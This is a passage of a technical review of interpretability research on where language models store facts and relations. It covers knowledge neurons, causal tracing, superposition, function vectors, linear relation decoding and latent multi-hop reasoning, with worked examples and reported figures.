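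Grammar was concentrated in about as few neurons as facts were, and in the same upper layers. The search therefore doesn't identify a special store for facts, though a network could in principle keep both in a few neurons. The stronger objection is that the neurons had little control over the answer. Editing the grammar neurons shifted probabilities considerably but reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2 percent of cases. For facts, an evaluation that Niu and colleagues cite put the success rate of edits between 1.7 and 47.9 percent, depending on the model and the dataset. They conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use, and that the rest of the network determines the final output.

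They also found that ROME's edits were closely tied to the wording. In GPT-2 XL, ROME changed a person's field of work in almost every case, but the model named the matching occupation only 52 percent of the time (for example, "linguist" after an edit to "linguistics"). In causal tracing, the division between an early MLP site and a late attention site disappeared for grammatical agreement and for many individual facts.

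*Darkness Visible* (2026) suggests why high-scoring neurons might control so little. It repeated the search on 20 prompts in one layer and found largely the same neurons each time, although the answers included "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for a prompt belonged to one group of 27, compared with 0.18 by chance. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. The paper interprets these neurons as routing information and normally pushing the model toward function words, while the fact arrives through attention. The test is small, but if these neurons stored the facts, they should have differed more between prompts, and zeroing them should have made the right answer less likely.

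### One fact in several wordings

If a few neurons store a fact, rewording the question should not change which neurons they are. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. For a fact with $k$ wordings, let $\mathcal{N}_i$ be the set of neurons that the search returns for wording $i$. Their consistency score is the share of all these neurons that appear for more than one wording:

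$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\big|\{n : n \text{ is in at least two of } \mathcal{N}_1, \dots, \mathcal{N}_k\}\big|}{\big|\mathcal{N}_1 \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{N}_k\big|}$$

Suppose three wordings of the Eiffel Tower's location return four neurons each. If two neurons each appear for two of the wordings and the rest appear only once, there are ten different neurons and the score is 0.2.

Chen and colleagues found that 77 percent of facts in LLaMA3-8B fell below their consistency threshold under all three search methods they tried, compared with 55 percent in LLaMA2-7B and 42 percent in GPT-2. Another way of setting the threshold gave 70, 70 and 53 percent. Even the facts that counted as consistent in LLaMA3-8B had average scores below 0.2.

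All three search methods build on the same gradient technique, so some of the disagreement between wordings could be noise. Erasure experiments make it unlikely that noise explains all of it. Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights of the neurons found for one wording of a fact in LLaMA3-8B. For inconsistent facts, the score for removing the answer was 0.34 on that wording but only 0.04 on other wordings. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. If the search had returned random neurons for the inconsistent facts, erasing them should have failed on the original wording too.

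Zeroing the neurons for all wordings at once raised the score on other wordings from 0.04 to 0.40, but the score for preserving unrelated facts fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, roughly doubled. Chen and colleagues propose that neurons correspond to a particular query instead of a fact, and that attention selects which neurons to use. In support of this, suppressing the strongest attention scores lowered the activation of the neurons for the current wording and hardly changed that of the neurons for other wordings.

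Tracing results also shifted with the wording in *KnowledgeDebugger*. For its two Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was already among the ten words the activations most strongly suggested at layers 3 and 2, more than ten layers before the layers that tracing identified. The layer with the largest tracing effect may therefore come well after the answer can first be read from the activations.

### Several routes through the layers

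A fact could depend on a single layer even if different wordings of it involve different neurons. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process an entity's name before the model can answer. They used 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

They first froze the entity's representation at one layer and copied it into all later layers, so that those layers could not change it. On average, the models still gave the answer when the representation was frozen from about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. Next, they tested which of the earlier layers were necessary. While the model processed "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they replaced the activations in some layers with those from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model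 still answered "German", the original activations in those layers were not necessary.

The resulting paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial embedding as a step. A third of Llama's paths and 79 percent of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. For more than 80 percent of the prompts in each model, Hochman and colleagues also found another set of layers that could produce the answer. These alternative paths were longer and ended much deeper in the network.

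These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a fact is stored in one layer. But the main paths ended within the first quarter of the network, so they support a compact early stage of recall spread over several layers. It is unclear whether the models use the alternative paths normally or only when an intervention blocks the main one. Hochman and colleagues think the need for several steps could explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. An edit might succeed at any step the computation has to pass through, even if the fact came from elsewhere.

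### Recall and guesswork

A model can also give a correct answer without recalling the fact. For example, it might answer that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden only because her name sounds Swedish. Most tracing studies select prompts by whether the model answers them correctly, so they may mix recalled facts with guesses of this kind. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the 1,209 CounterFact statements that earlier work had used to study GPT-2 XL. They judged that the model probably relies on surface cues for 510 of them, and that 365 concern subjects too obscure for it to have memorized.

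They then built four sets of prompts for each of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. The first set isolated surface cues by using invented people, about whom the models could not have memorized anything, and keeping only predictions that were stable across wordings. The second contained guesses, defined as predictions that appeared for only one wording. The third tested exact recall and required a correct, stable answer about a well-known subject, with no sign of a surface cue. The fourth contained ordinary text that didn't call for a fact.

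Causal tracing results differed across the sets. For exact recall, the effect peaked clearly in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, as in the standard account. For surface cues, no site was decisive. For guesses and ordinary text, late layers at the last position mattered most. Blocking attention to the subject in GPT-2 XL lowered the probability of the answer by about 80 percent for exact recall, 40 percent for guesses and 7 percent for ordinary text. When Saynova and colleagues mixed recall, surface cues and guesses in equal parts, the average matched the standard account, even though two thirds of the prompts did not show that pattern on their own.

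This is some of the best evidence for the localized picture, because the early site stands out most clearly when the model is most likely to be recalling a fact. But the filters missed some surface cues, and GPT-2 XL's exact-recall set covers only 191 distinct facts. Results within each set also varied with the probability the model gave its answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* similarly found that localization tends to be sharper for high-confidence facts, so part of the peak may reflect confidence rather than recall.

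The same problem affects any comparison between attribute facts and causal knowledge. If a model guesses more often when asked why iron rusts than when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, tracing could make the causal knowledge look more spread out even if the model stores both kinds in the same way.

### Superposition

Knowledge that looks scattered across neurons may be compact when the same activations are described another way. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied small networks that exhibit superposition, meaning that they represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being made of iron, that the network represents as a direction in activation space.

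Consider a layer with two neurons and three features, "in Paris", "made of iron" and "a museum". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through this arrangement, with the three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The layer's activation $h$ is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction and replaces any negative result with zero. If the input is made of iron and has neither of the other properties, then $h = w_2$. The three dot products are $-\tfrac12$, $1$ and $-\tfrac12$, which become 0, 1 and 0, so the network reads all three features correctly from two neurons.

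Features interfere with each other when they occur together. For an iron structure in Paris, $h = w_1 + w_2$ and the readings are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and 0, so the right features register at half strength. For an iron museum in Paris, the three directions cancel and $h$ is zero, as if no feature were present. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. In one of Elhage and colleagues' toy models, a network with two dimensions and five features represented only the two most important features when features were common. It represented all five when each was absent 90 percent of the time.

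In the example, the first neuron responds to all three features and the second to two of them. Someone searching neuron by neuron would conclude that "made of iron" is distributed, and that its neurons also respond to unrelated properties. Along the direction $w_2$, however, the same feature is a single number. Neurons that respond to several features don't prove superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than dimensions and the features don't interfere.

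This weakens the evidence from knowledge neurons, since a fact could involve many neurons and still have a compact representation. It does less to explain the results of Hochman and colleagues, because choosing better directions within one layer cannot reduce a computation that needs six layers to a single layer.

Researchers don't know a real language model's feature directions in advance, so they use sparse autoencoders to estimate them. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) compared such features in Gemma-2 9B with those from standard statistical methods and with random directions. The autoencoder's features scored about 1.3 times as high as the best alternative on a measure of how much the answer's probability changed.

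Other results are less favourable. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) tested whether three autoencoders could separate a city's country from its continent. Only one did as well as the model's ordinary neurons. None matched features learned with labelled examples, so useful directions existed but the autoencoders didn't isolate them as well. Shi and colleagues also describe autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

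An autoencoder can also split one feature of the network into several. It might learn a single direction for "in Paris" but separate directions for rust on ships, rust on nails and rust on bridges. Counting directions would then make knowledge about rusting look more distributed than knowledge about Paris, even if the model represented both just as compactly.

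## Where is the relation represented, as distinct from the entity?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing by adding noise to the subject of a fact and leaving the relation words intact. This can find activations that depend on the subject, but it reveals little about how the model handles the relation. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, added noise to the relation words instead. In "The capital of Kenya is", for example, this would obscure "The capital of" and leave "Kenya" intact. They traced 1,207 factual statements through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

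Restoring early activations at the relation words had a strong effect. So did restoring middle attention layers at the last relation word and late layers at the end of the prompt. Wei and colleagues link relations to higher MLP layers and middle-to-upper attention layers, whereas tracing from the subject had pointed to lower MLP layers. They conclude that attention modules store a significant part of a model's relational knowledge.

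The tracing results don't establish this. To complete the sentence about Kenya, a model needs a signal in its activations that the answer should be a capital. It also needs knowledge about capitals that it learned in training and stored in its weights, such as that Nairobi is Kenya's. Noise on the relation words removes the signal, so tracing finds the activations that can restore it. Attention would have to carry that signal to the end of the prompt regardless of where the model stores its knowledge of capitals.

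### Editing the entity and editing the relation

Wei and colleagues also edited facts through both the entity and the relation. They reasoned that an entity and a relation in the same triple define one piece of knowledge, so changing either should change the whole. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-J produced the intended answer after they edited it with ROME.

| What the edit changed | Entity tests | Entity tests, rephrased | Relation tests | Relation tests, rephrased |
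|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relation | 31.0 | 31.9 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| The entity | 100.0 | 99.5 | 91.4 | 74.5 |

Wei and colleagues take this asymmetry as evidence that models store entities and relations separately. But if they were stored separately, edits should not carry over in either direction, and edits to the entity scored 91 percent on the relation tests. They also report no scores for the unedited model, so it is unclear how much of the 91 percent, or of the 31 percent, is due to the edits.

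Replacing the object in (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris) could give the claim that the tower is in Rome, while replacing the relation could give the claim that it is named after Paris. Neither claim implies the other, so a model could also learn one without the other even if it stored each triple in a single place. In GPT-2 XL, five editing methods that change the weights in different ways all scored between 22 and 28 percent on the entity tests after an edit to the relation. Such similar scores suggest that the results depended more on the tests than on where the edits were made.

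Wei and colleagues give no sample prompts for either test and do not name the dataset. It may be RaKE, a benchmark from *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) that has separate entity and relation prompts and tests more than whether the model predicts the object. If the relation tests require an answer other than the object, a low score on the entity tests could reflect only the difference in format. ROME edits already fail to carry over when a prompt reverses the subject and object.

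### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, isolated a signal for the relation shared by a prompt's examples. They gave models lists of examples, such as countries paired with their capitals, followed by a new country. In a second set of prompts, they shuffled the answers so the examples no longer showed a consistent relation. As the model processed the shuffled prompts, they replaced one attention head's output at a time with its average output on the intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

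In GPT-J, they selected the ten heads (out of 448) with the largest average effect across many tasks. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads. Todd and colleagues added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of prompts that contained no examples. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J, and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with the country-capital vector it continued with Amsterdam.

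The same function vector works for many countries, so it cannot by itself specify Amsterdam rather than Oslo. The model still has to find the capital, and adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, presumably because too few layers remained to find it. The main tests also used only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. These results therefore show that a function vector can make the model retrieve knowledge it already has, not that the vector contains that knowledge.

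A function vector encodes more than a list of plausible answers, however. The country-capital vector, when converted into vocabulary words, gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" among its top results. But when Todd and colleagues built a new vector to match only the original's top 100 words, accuracy fell from 83 to 58 percent for capitals and from 48 to 5 percent for antonyms. They could also combine some vectors by addition and subtraction. They took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", subtracted the one for "copy the first item" and added the one for "copy the last item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the last country's capital 60 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when it had ten examples of that task. The same arithmetic worked poorly for several other tasks, including antonyms and translation.

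Todd and colleagues added function vectors to prompts but did not remove them, so it is unclear whether a model needs them to answer an ordinary question. The technique may also depend on the model and the format. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tended to work only at the colon before an answer. In Gemma 3 models, the vectors did not trigger tasks in prompts without examples.

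### Swapping the entity or the relation

To compare the two kinds of information in one experiment, Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer in GPT-2 small with the same layer's output from another prompt. They did this only at the last token. They then measured the change in $Y$, the difference between the scores of the correct answer and an incorrect one, and scaled it by how much $Y$ normally varies between prompts:

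$$\mathrm{ST}_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The other prompt could share the subject, the relation or neither, with 141 pairs of prompts in each condition. In the first MLP layer (layer 0), the score was 0.214 when both differed, 0.172 when only the relation differed and 0.081 when only the subject differed. In attention layer 9, the score was 0.067 when both differed. It fell to 0.014 when only the relation differed, but stayed about the same when only the subject differed. The early MLP layer therefore mainly tracks the relation, and the later attention layer mainly tracks the subject, which fits the late extraction stage in the three-stage account of recall.

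The early signal may largely reflect the prompt's wording rather than the relation itself. The last token in these prompts is often part of the relation's wording, such as "by" in "is owned by", and only one attention layer can bring in information from other words before the first MLP layer. Two prompts with the same relation may also share a template. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity by describing the layer as sensitive to the relation or template. Swaps between differently worded prompts about the same relation would help separate the effect of the relation from that of its wording.

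Later layers use the signal. When Guo and colleagues held the late attention and MLP layers at their normal outputs, this removed 82 percent of the disruption from a swap in the first MLP layer. That layer would have looked less important if they had zeroed outputs instead of swapping them, because it ranked first of 24 components by swapping but ninth by zeroing. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most important component for factual recall was also in the first layer, but it was attention rather than the MLP. None of these measurements covers the subject's position, where earlier studies found that MLP layers retrieve attributes.

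### Reading the relation from attention heads

Linear probes can also identify the relation in naturally written sentences. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) asked four models to fill in the blanks in sentences with the entities removed, such as one describing a woman as the wife of one person and the mother of another. Just before the model wrote the object, a probe trained on five examples of each of five relations had to identify which one the sentence expressed.

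In Llama-3.1-8B, probes on the separate contributions of individual attention heads identified the relation correctly 91 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. Probes on the full activations at the same point reached 87 percent. When Popovič and Färber kept only what the heads had copied from the subject's last token, accuracy was between 60 and 65 percent. Most of the remaining information presumably came from the words that express the relation, such as "mother of". The subject still helps because its type narrows the options. If the subject is a star, for instance, the relation is more likely to involve a constellation than a mother.

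When probes had to choose among 16 relations, their performance varied widely. Their combined score for precision and recall was 99 percent for "constellation" but only 40 percent for "part of". Popovič and Färber found that probes were more precise for relations with fewer distinct objects in Wikidata, and less precise when the same pairs of entities tended to be linked by several relations. "Causes" can take almost anything as its object, so we should expect probes to struggle with it for this reason alone. A poor probe score for "causes" would therefore be weak evidence that a model stores causal knowledge in a more distributed way.

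Precision was also higher when the example sentences for a relation used similar words, so the probes may rely on vocabulary. But only 5 to 8 percent of errors clearly fit that explanation. The other correlations come from just 16 relations, and Popovič and Färber did not test whether the models use the information the probes detect.

### Linear relation decoding

Once a model has identified the relation, it must get from the subject to the object. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single linear formula could approximate this step for every subject of a relation:

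$$o \approx Ws + b$$

Here $s$ is the residual stream at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and $o$ is the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the object. Each relation has its own matrix $W$ and vector $b$, which are the same for all subjects.

They obtained $W$ from the model itself instead of training it. Let $F$ be the model's own computation from $s$ to $o$ for a prompt about the relation. For an example subject $s_i$, the Jacobian $J_i$ is the matrix that describes how each entry of $o$ responds to a small change in each entry of $s$. Near that subject,

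$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i(s - s_i)$$

Averaging over $n = 8$ examples gives

$$W = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J_i, \qquad b = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

This $W$ underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied it by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J).

An invented example shows what such a matrix would and wouldn't contain. Suppose a subject's vector has four entries, which stand for Paris, Rome, iron and stone. The Eiffel Tower is $(1,0,1,0)$ and the Colosseum is $(0,1,0,1)$. With $b = 0$, the matrices for a landmark's city and its material could be

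$$W_{\text{city}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{material}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Applying $W_{\text{city}}$ to the Eiffel Tower's vector gives $(1,0)$, or Paris, and applying it to the Colosseum's gives $(0,1)$, or Rome. Each landmark's location must already be in its vector $s$, because the matrix only selects the right part of that vector.

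Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations and checked how often the formula's top word matched the model's own answer for new subjects. They also ran the formula backwards. To turn an answer $o$ into another answer $o'$, they added $W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$ to the subject's vector, where $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. In the example, changing Paris to Rome would turn the Eiffel Tower into $(0,1,1,0)$, an iron tower in Rome. The table gives simple averages over the relations in each category for GPT-J, in percent. (The remaining seven relations concern biases, such as the gender associated with an occupation.)

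| Kind of relation | Number of relations | Formula matches the model | Backwards edit succeeds | Lowest and highest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 48 | 72 | Company's CEO 6, country's largest city 92 |
| Commonsense | 8 | 64 | 88 | Tool for a task 29, substance's phase of matter 87 |
| Linguistic | 6 | 78 | 92 | Word's last letter 57, adjective's comparative 98 |

The backwards edits succeeded, which shows that $W$ identifies directions the model uses. But no linear method matched GPT-J's answers about company CEOs more than 6 percent of the time, even though the model correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. It must retrieve this knowledge in a more complicated way.

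The commonsense relations are triples like any other, such as the colour of a fruit, and some have very few possible answers, with three phases of matter compared with 287 CEOs. Their higher average therefore does not mean that explanatory knowledge has a simpler form. Hernandez and colleagues list physical relations, logical inference and multi-hop reasoning among the things they did not test.

### What a relation matrix extracts

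Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied the matrix for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Many of the swaps worked, although a matrix that represented one particular relation should work poorly for any other. The matrices for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait were almost interchangeable, with accuracies of around 65 percent in every combination. Relations whose answer is a country formed another such group.

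Christ and colleagues conclude that the matrices extract broad properties, such as "country" or "gender", rather than distinct relations. This matches the invented example, in which $W_{\text{city}}$ would work just as well for a museum or a restaurant whose vector had the same layout. The team also replaced all 47 matrices, which had 788 million parameters in total, with a shared structure that had under a million. It still gave more accurate answers than matrices computed by Hernandez and colleagues' method. But when they used such a structure to generate matrices for new relations, it succeeded only for relations very close to those in its training set, except in arithmetic, where it was 96 percent accurate on new operations like "add 6" or "multiply by 9".

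Whether a matrix can decode a relation well seems to depend largely on the subject. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, used prompts of the form "France is known for" to estimate what OLMo-3-7B was ready to produce about each subject. They then checked how highly this estimate ranked the model's answer to a specific question, such as what the country's capital is. Across 28 relations, the ranking correlated at 0.74 with how well linear decoding worked, although the estimate used no information about the relations.

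Linear decoding matched the model's answer 87.5 percent of the time for capitals but only 7.5 percent for people's fathers, probably because a country's representation features its capital prominently, whereas few people are known for who their father is. A linear formula can still do well on an attribute the subject isn't known for if there are few possible answers, as with the two options for a name's gender. Scores can also be misleading because both studies check only the first token of an answer. For 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, OLMo-3-7B's answer began with "University", so a formula could score well without identifying the institution.

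### Relation-specific neurons

Neither function vectors nor relation matrices show which weights a model needs to handle a relation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied this by disabling neurons in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. For each of 12 relations, they ranked the MLP neurons by how well their activity distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about the others. They then set the outputs of the top 3,000 (about 0.4 percent of the MLP neurons in the smaller model) to zero and tested 50 facts about subjects not used in the search.

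For most relations, disabling the neurons identified for that relation clearly lowered accuracy, while disabling 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The test used new subjects, so the neurons can't simply have stored facts about the subjects used to find them. These neurons were mostly in the middle layers. Disabling neurons found with English prompts usually lowered accuracy in other languages too, so the neurons respond to more than particular English words.

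The number of neurons that mattered varied greatly between relations. Disabling 50 reduced accuracy at naming a star's constellation from 80 to 50 percent, but the model still named about 20 percent of people's occupations correctly with 50,000 disabled. The effect was also cumulative. Liu and colleagues identified 103 questions that the smaller model answered correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but not without the top 3,000. Disabling only the additional 2,000 affected 25 of them, so most of the failures required disabling neurons from both groups.

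The relations did not each have a separate set of neurons. Those for a person's mother and father shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, though their subjects also overlapped heavily. Disabling the neurons for company CEOs slightly improved the models' answers about company headquarters, and many such side effects differed between the two model sizes. How specific the neurons are to a relation is therefore a matter of degree, and 3,000 neurons spread over several layers are much less localized than ten attention heads.

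Accuracy may have dropped because the neurons help the model recognize that a prompt asks for, say, a constellation, or because they help retrieve the constellation itself. Liu and colleagues selected the neurons by their response to prompts that name the relation and tested them on prompts built from the same templates, so the results fit either explanation. To distinguish the two, researchers could disable the neurons and then add the function vector for the same relation. If this restored the right answers, the neurons had mainly helped the model recognize the question. If it did not, the damage would more likely be to retrieval or to the stored facts.

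## How does a model combine two facts without writing out the steps?

A model can complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with a single stored fact. Many questions need more than one, and some require the model to find one fact before it can look up the next. For example, to name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died, the model needs to find that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

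The model has to make two hops, from Tesla to 86 and from 86 to radon. The question mentions neither 86 nor radon, so both facts must come from the model's weights. The unstated intermediate answer, 86, is called the bridge entity, or here a bridge value, because it is a number.

A model that can write out its reasoning, called chain of thought, can begin with "Tesla died at 86" and then recall which element has atomic number 86. In latent multi-hop reasoning, the model has to answer immediately, so it must combine the facts inside the network. Its success depends partly on which layers store the facts, because a transformer always runs its layers in the same order.

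### The ordering problem

Suppose a 32-layer model recalls Tesla's age in layer 12 and stores the names of the elements in layers 5 to 8. It can answer "Which element has atomic number 86?" because "86" is in the prompt and is therefore available by layer 5. In the Tesla question, 86 first appears in layer 12, after layers 5 to 8 have run. The model stores the fact that element 86 is radon but can no longer look it up, unless the fact is also available in a later layer.

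Extra words in the prompt don't remove this obstacle. Attention lets a later token position read what earlier positions have computed, but only from lower layers, so information can't move back to a lower layer. Chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes "86" into the text and then processes it from the first layer.

A model can get the right answer without solving the ordering problem. It might have memorized the answer to the whole question as a single fact, or it might guess from part of the wording. These shortcuts, as researchers call them, are likely for some popular questions, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", because many texts mention the song and Yoko Ono together.

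### Evidence for a bridge

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested for each hop separately in three sizes of Llama 2. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where Stevie Wonder is the bridge between the two facts. To measure how strongly a model recalled the bridge, they converted the residual stream at the end of the song's title into scores for vocabulary words. They compared the score for Stevie Wonder with his score when the prompt named a different song, "Thriller". At the best layer, the original song gave the higher score 71 percent of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78 percent in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 50 percent by chance.

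The second hop should use the bridge. If it does, recalling Stevie Wonder more strongly should make the model's predictions more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Let $x$ be the activation, $R(x)$ the recall score and $C(x)$ the similarity between the predictions for the two prompts. Yang and colleagues shifted $x$ slightly in the direction that increases $R$ fastest and checked whether $C$ increased too:

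$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, C\big(x + \alpha \nabla R(x)\big)\Big|_{\alpha=0} = \nabla C(x) \cdot \nabla R(x)$$

This was positive in 64 percent of cases for the smallest model and 61 percent for the largest, again at the best layer, where chance would give 50 percent. Larger models were therefore better at finding the bridge but no better at using it. Both signs of reasoning occurred together in about 40 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent by chance. This rate varied widely between types of question. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types showed both signs in more than 64 percent of cases.

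These percentages measure how often the predictions became more similar, however slightly, so they are not success rates. Yang and colleagues also looked at one layer and one position at a time, and would have missed a computation spread over several layers or positions.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, followed both hops through the layers of six Llama and Pythia models. To exclude shortcuts, they removed part of each question and discarded the question if the model still answered correctly. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the shortened versions were "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". They also checked that the model could name the performer when asked directly.

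Biran and colleagues read the activations with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a separate prompt and has the model generate a description of what it represents. On questions the models answered correctly, the method recovered the bridge from the end of the song's title in 46 to 75 percent of cases, and the final answer from the last position in 71 to 86 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 40 layers, the bridge first became readable at layer 7.7 on average and the answer at layer 16.9. They also detected information passing between the two positions in most cases, usually in the middle layers. We would expect this order if the model found John Lennon first and then used him to find Yoko Ono.

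Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) provide stronger causal evidence in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They trained a more interpretable model, with 30 million features, to approximate Haiku's MLP layers, and used it to trace which features influenced which others. They found a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas, together with the request for a capital, to Austin.

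They then tested the path by changing activations in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

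Putting California in place of Texas produced Sacramento, which should not have happened if Claude had only memorized Austin as the answer to the whole question. The model must have been able to look up a state's capital after identifying the state. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin, so the model didn't rely on the two-step path alone. Because their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successful cases, the example shows that a model can take both steps internally but not that it usually does.

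### Back-patching

If the ordering problem causes failures, feeding a late activation back into earlier layers should fix some of them. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching. They saved the residual stream from a later layer, inserted it at the same token position in an earlier layer, and ran the model from there. In the Tesla example, they could save the activation that represents 86 at layer 12 and insert it at layer 4. The model would then run layers 5 to 8 again, this time with 86 available.

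They applied the method to questions that a model got wrong even though it answered both single-fact questions correctly. For 32 to 66 percent of these, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. The models therefore had the knowledge they needed and could use it without any change to their weights.

However, a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some successes could be due to chance. Biran and colleagues also acknowledge that back-patching is impractical for answering questions, because nobody could know which pair to use without already knowing the answer.

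The proposed explanation also predicts that the bridge appears later when the model fails. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it first became readable at layer 11.9 on average for wrong answers and at layer 8.9 for correct ones. But in two of the six models, it appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers. In every Llama model, back-patching also worked at least slightly better at the last position than at the end of the first hop. A late bridge can therefore explain only some of the failures. Others seem to occur because the bridge appears in time but the model doesn't complete the second lookup.

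### Storing a fact twice

One solution to the ordering problem is to store a second copy of a fact in later layers. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found evidence in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* that small transformers learn to do this. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 20 invented facts about each of 2,000 entities. They also trained it on many two-hop questions built from 95 percent of these facts. The remaining 5 percent appeared only as single facts.

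The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it answered at most 9.2 percent of new two-hop questions correctly. Its accuracy on new combinations became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. But the model never learned to combine facts it had seen only individually, even after two million steps.

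Wang and colleagues used causal tracing and vocabulary readings to compare the model before and after this change. At first, it seemed to memorize most two-hop answers directly. Later, it found the bridge in the first five layers and looked up the second fact in the remaining layers, which required copies of the second-hop facts in the upper layers.

Storing facts twice still takes less space than memorizing every combination. Let $N$ be the number of single facts that appear in combinations and $\phi$ the number of two-hop training questions per fact. The two approaches then need to store

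$$N_{\text{memorize}} = (1 + \phi)N, \qquad N_{\text{two-step}} \le 2N$$

items. In one of the experiments, $N$ was 38,000 and $\phi$ was 7.2. Memorizing everything would take 311,600 items, while the two-step method would take at most 76,000. Wang and colleagues argue that this is why training eventually favours the two-step method. In support of this, the model generalized faster when $\phi$ was larger.

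The same account explains why the model fails on the other 5 percent of facts. If training never used a fact as a second hop, storing it in the upper layers would not have reduced the training loss. In the Tesla question, a model could correctly answer that element 86 is radon when asked directly, yet have no copy of that fact in the upper layers, where the second hop needs it.

Wang and colleagues trained another model to compare two entities, for example by age, and it didn't have this problem. Neither age depends on the other, so the model could retrieve both at the same time in the lower layers and compare them in the upper ones. It needed only one copy of each fact, and it learned to compare entities that had never appeared in its training comparisons. The difficulty therefore arises only when the model must use the result of one lookup to make another.

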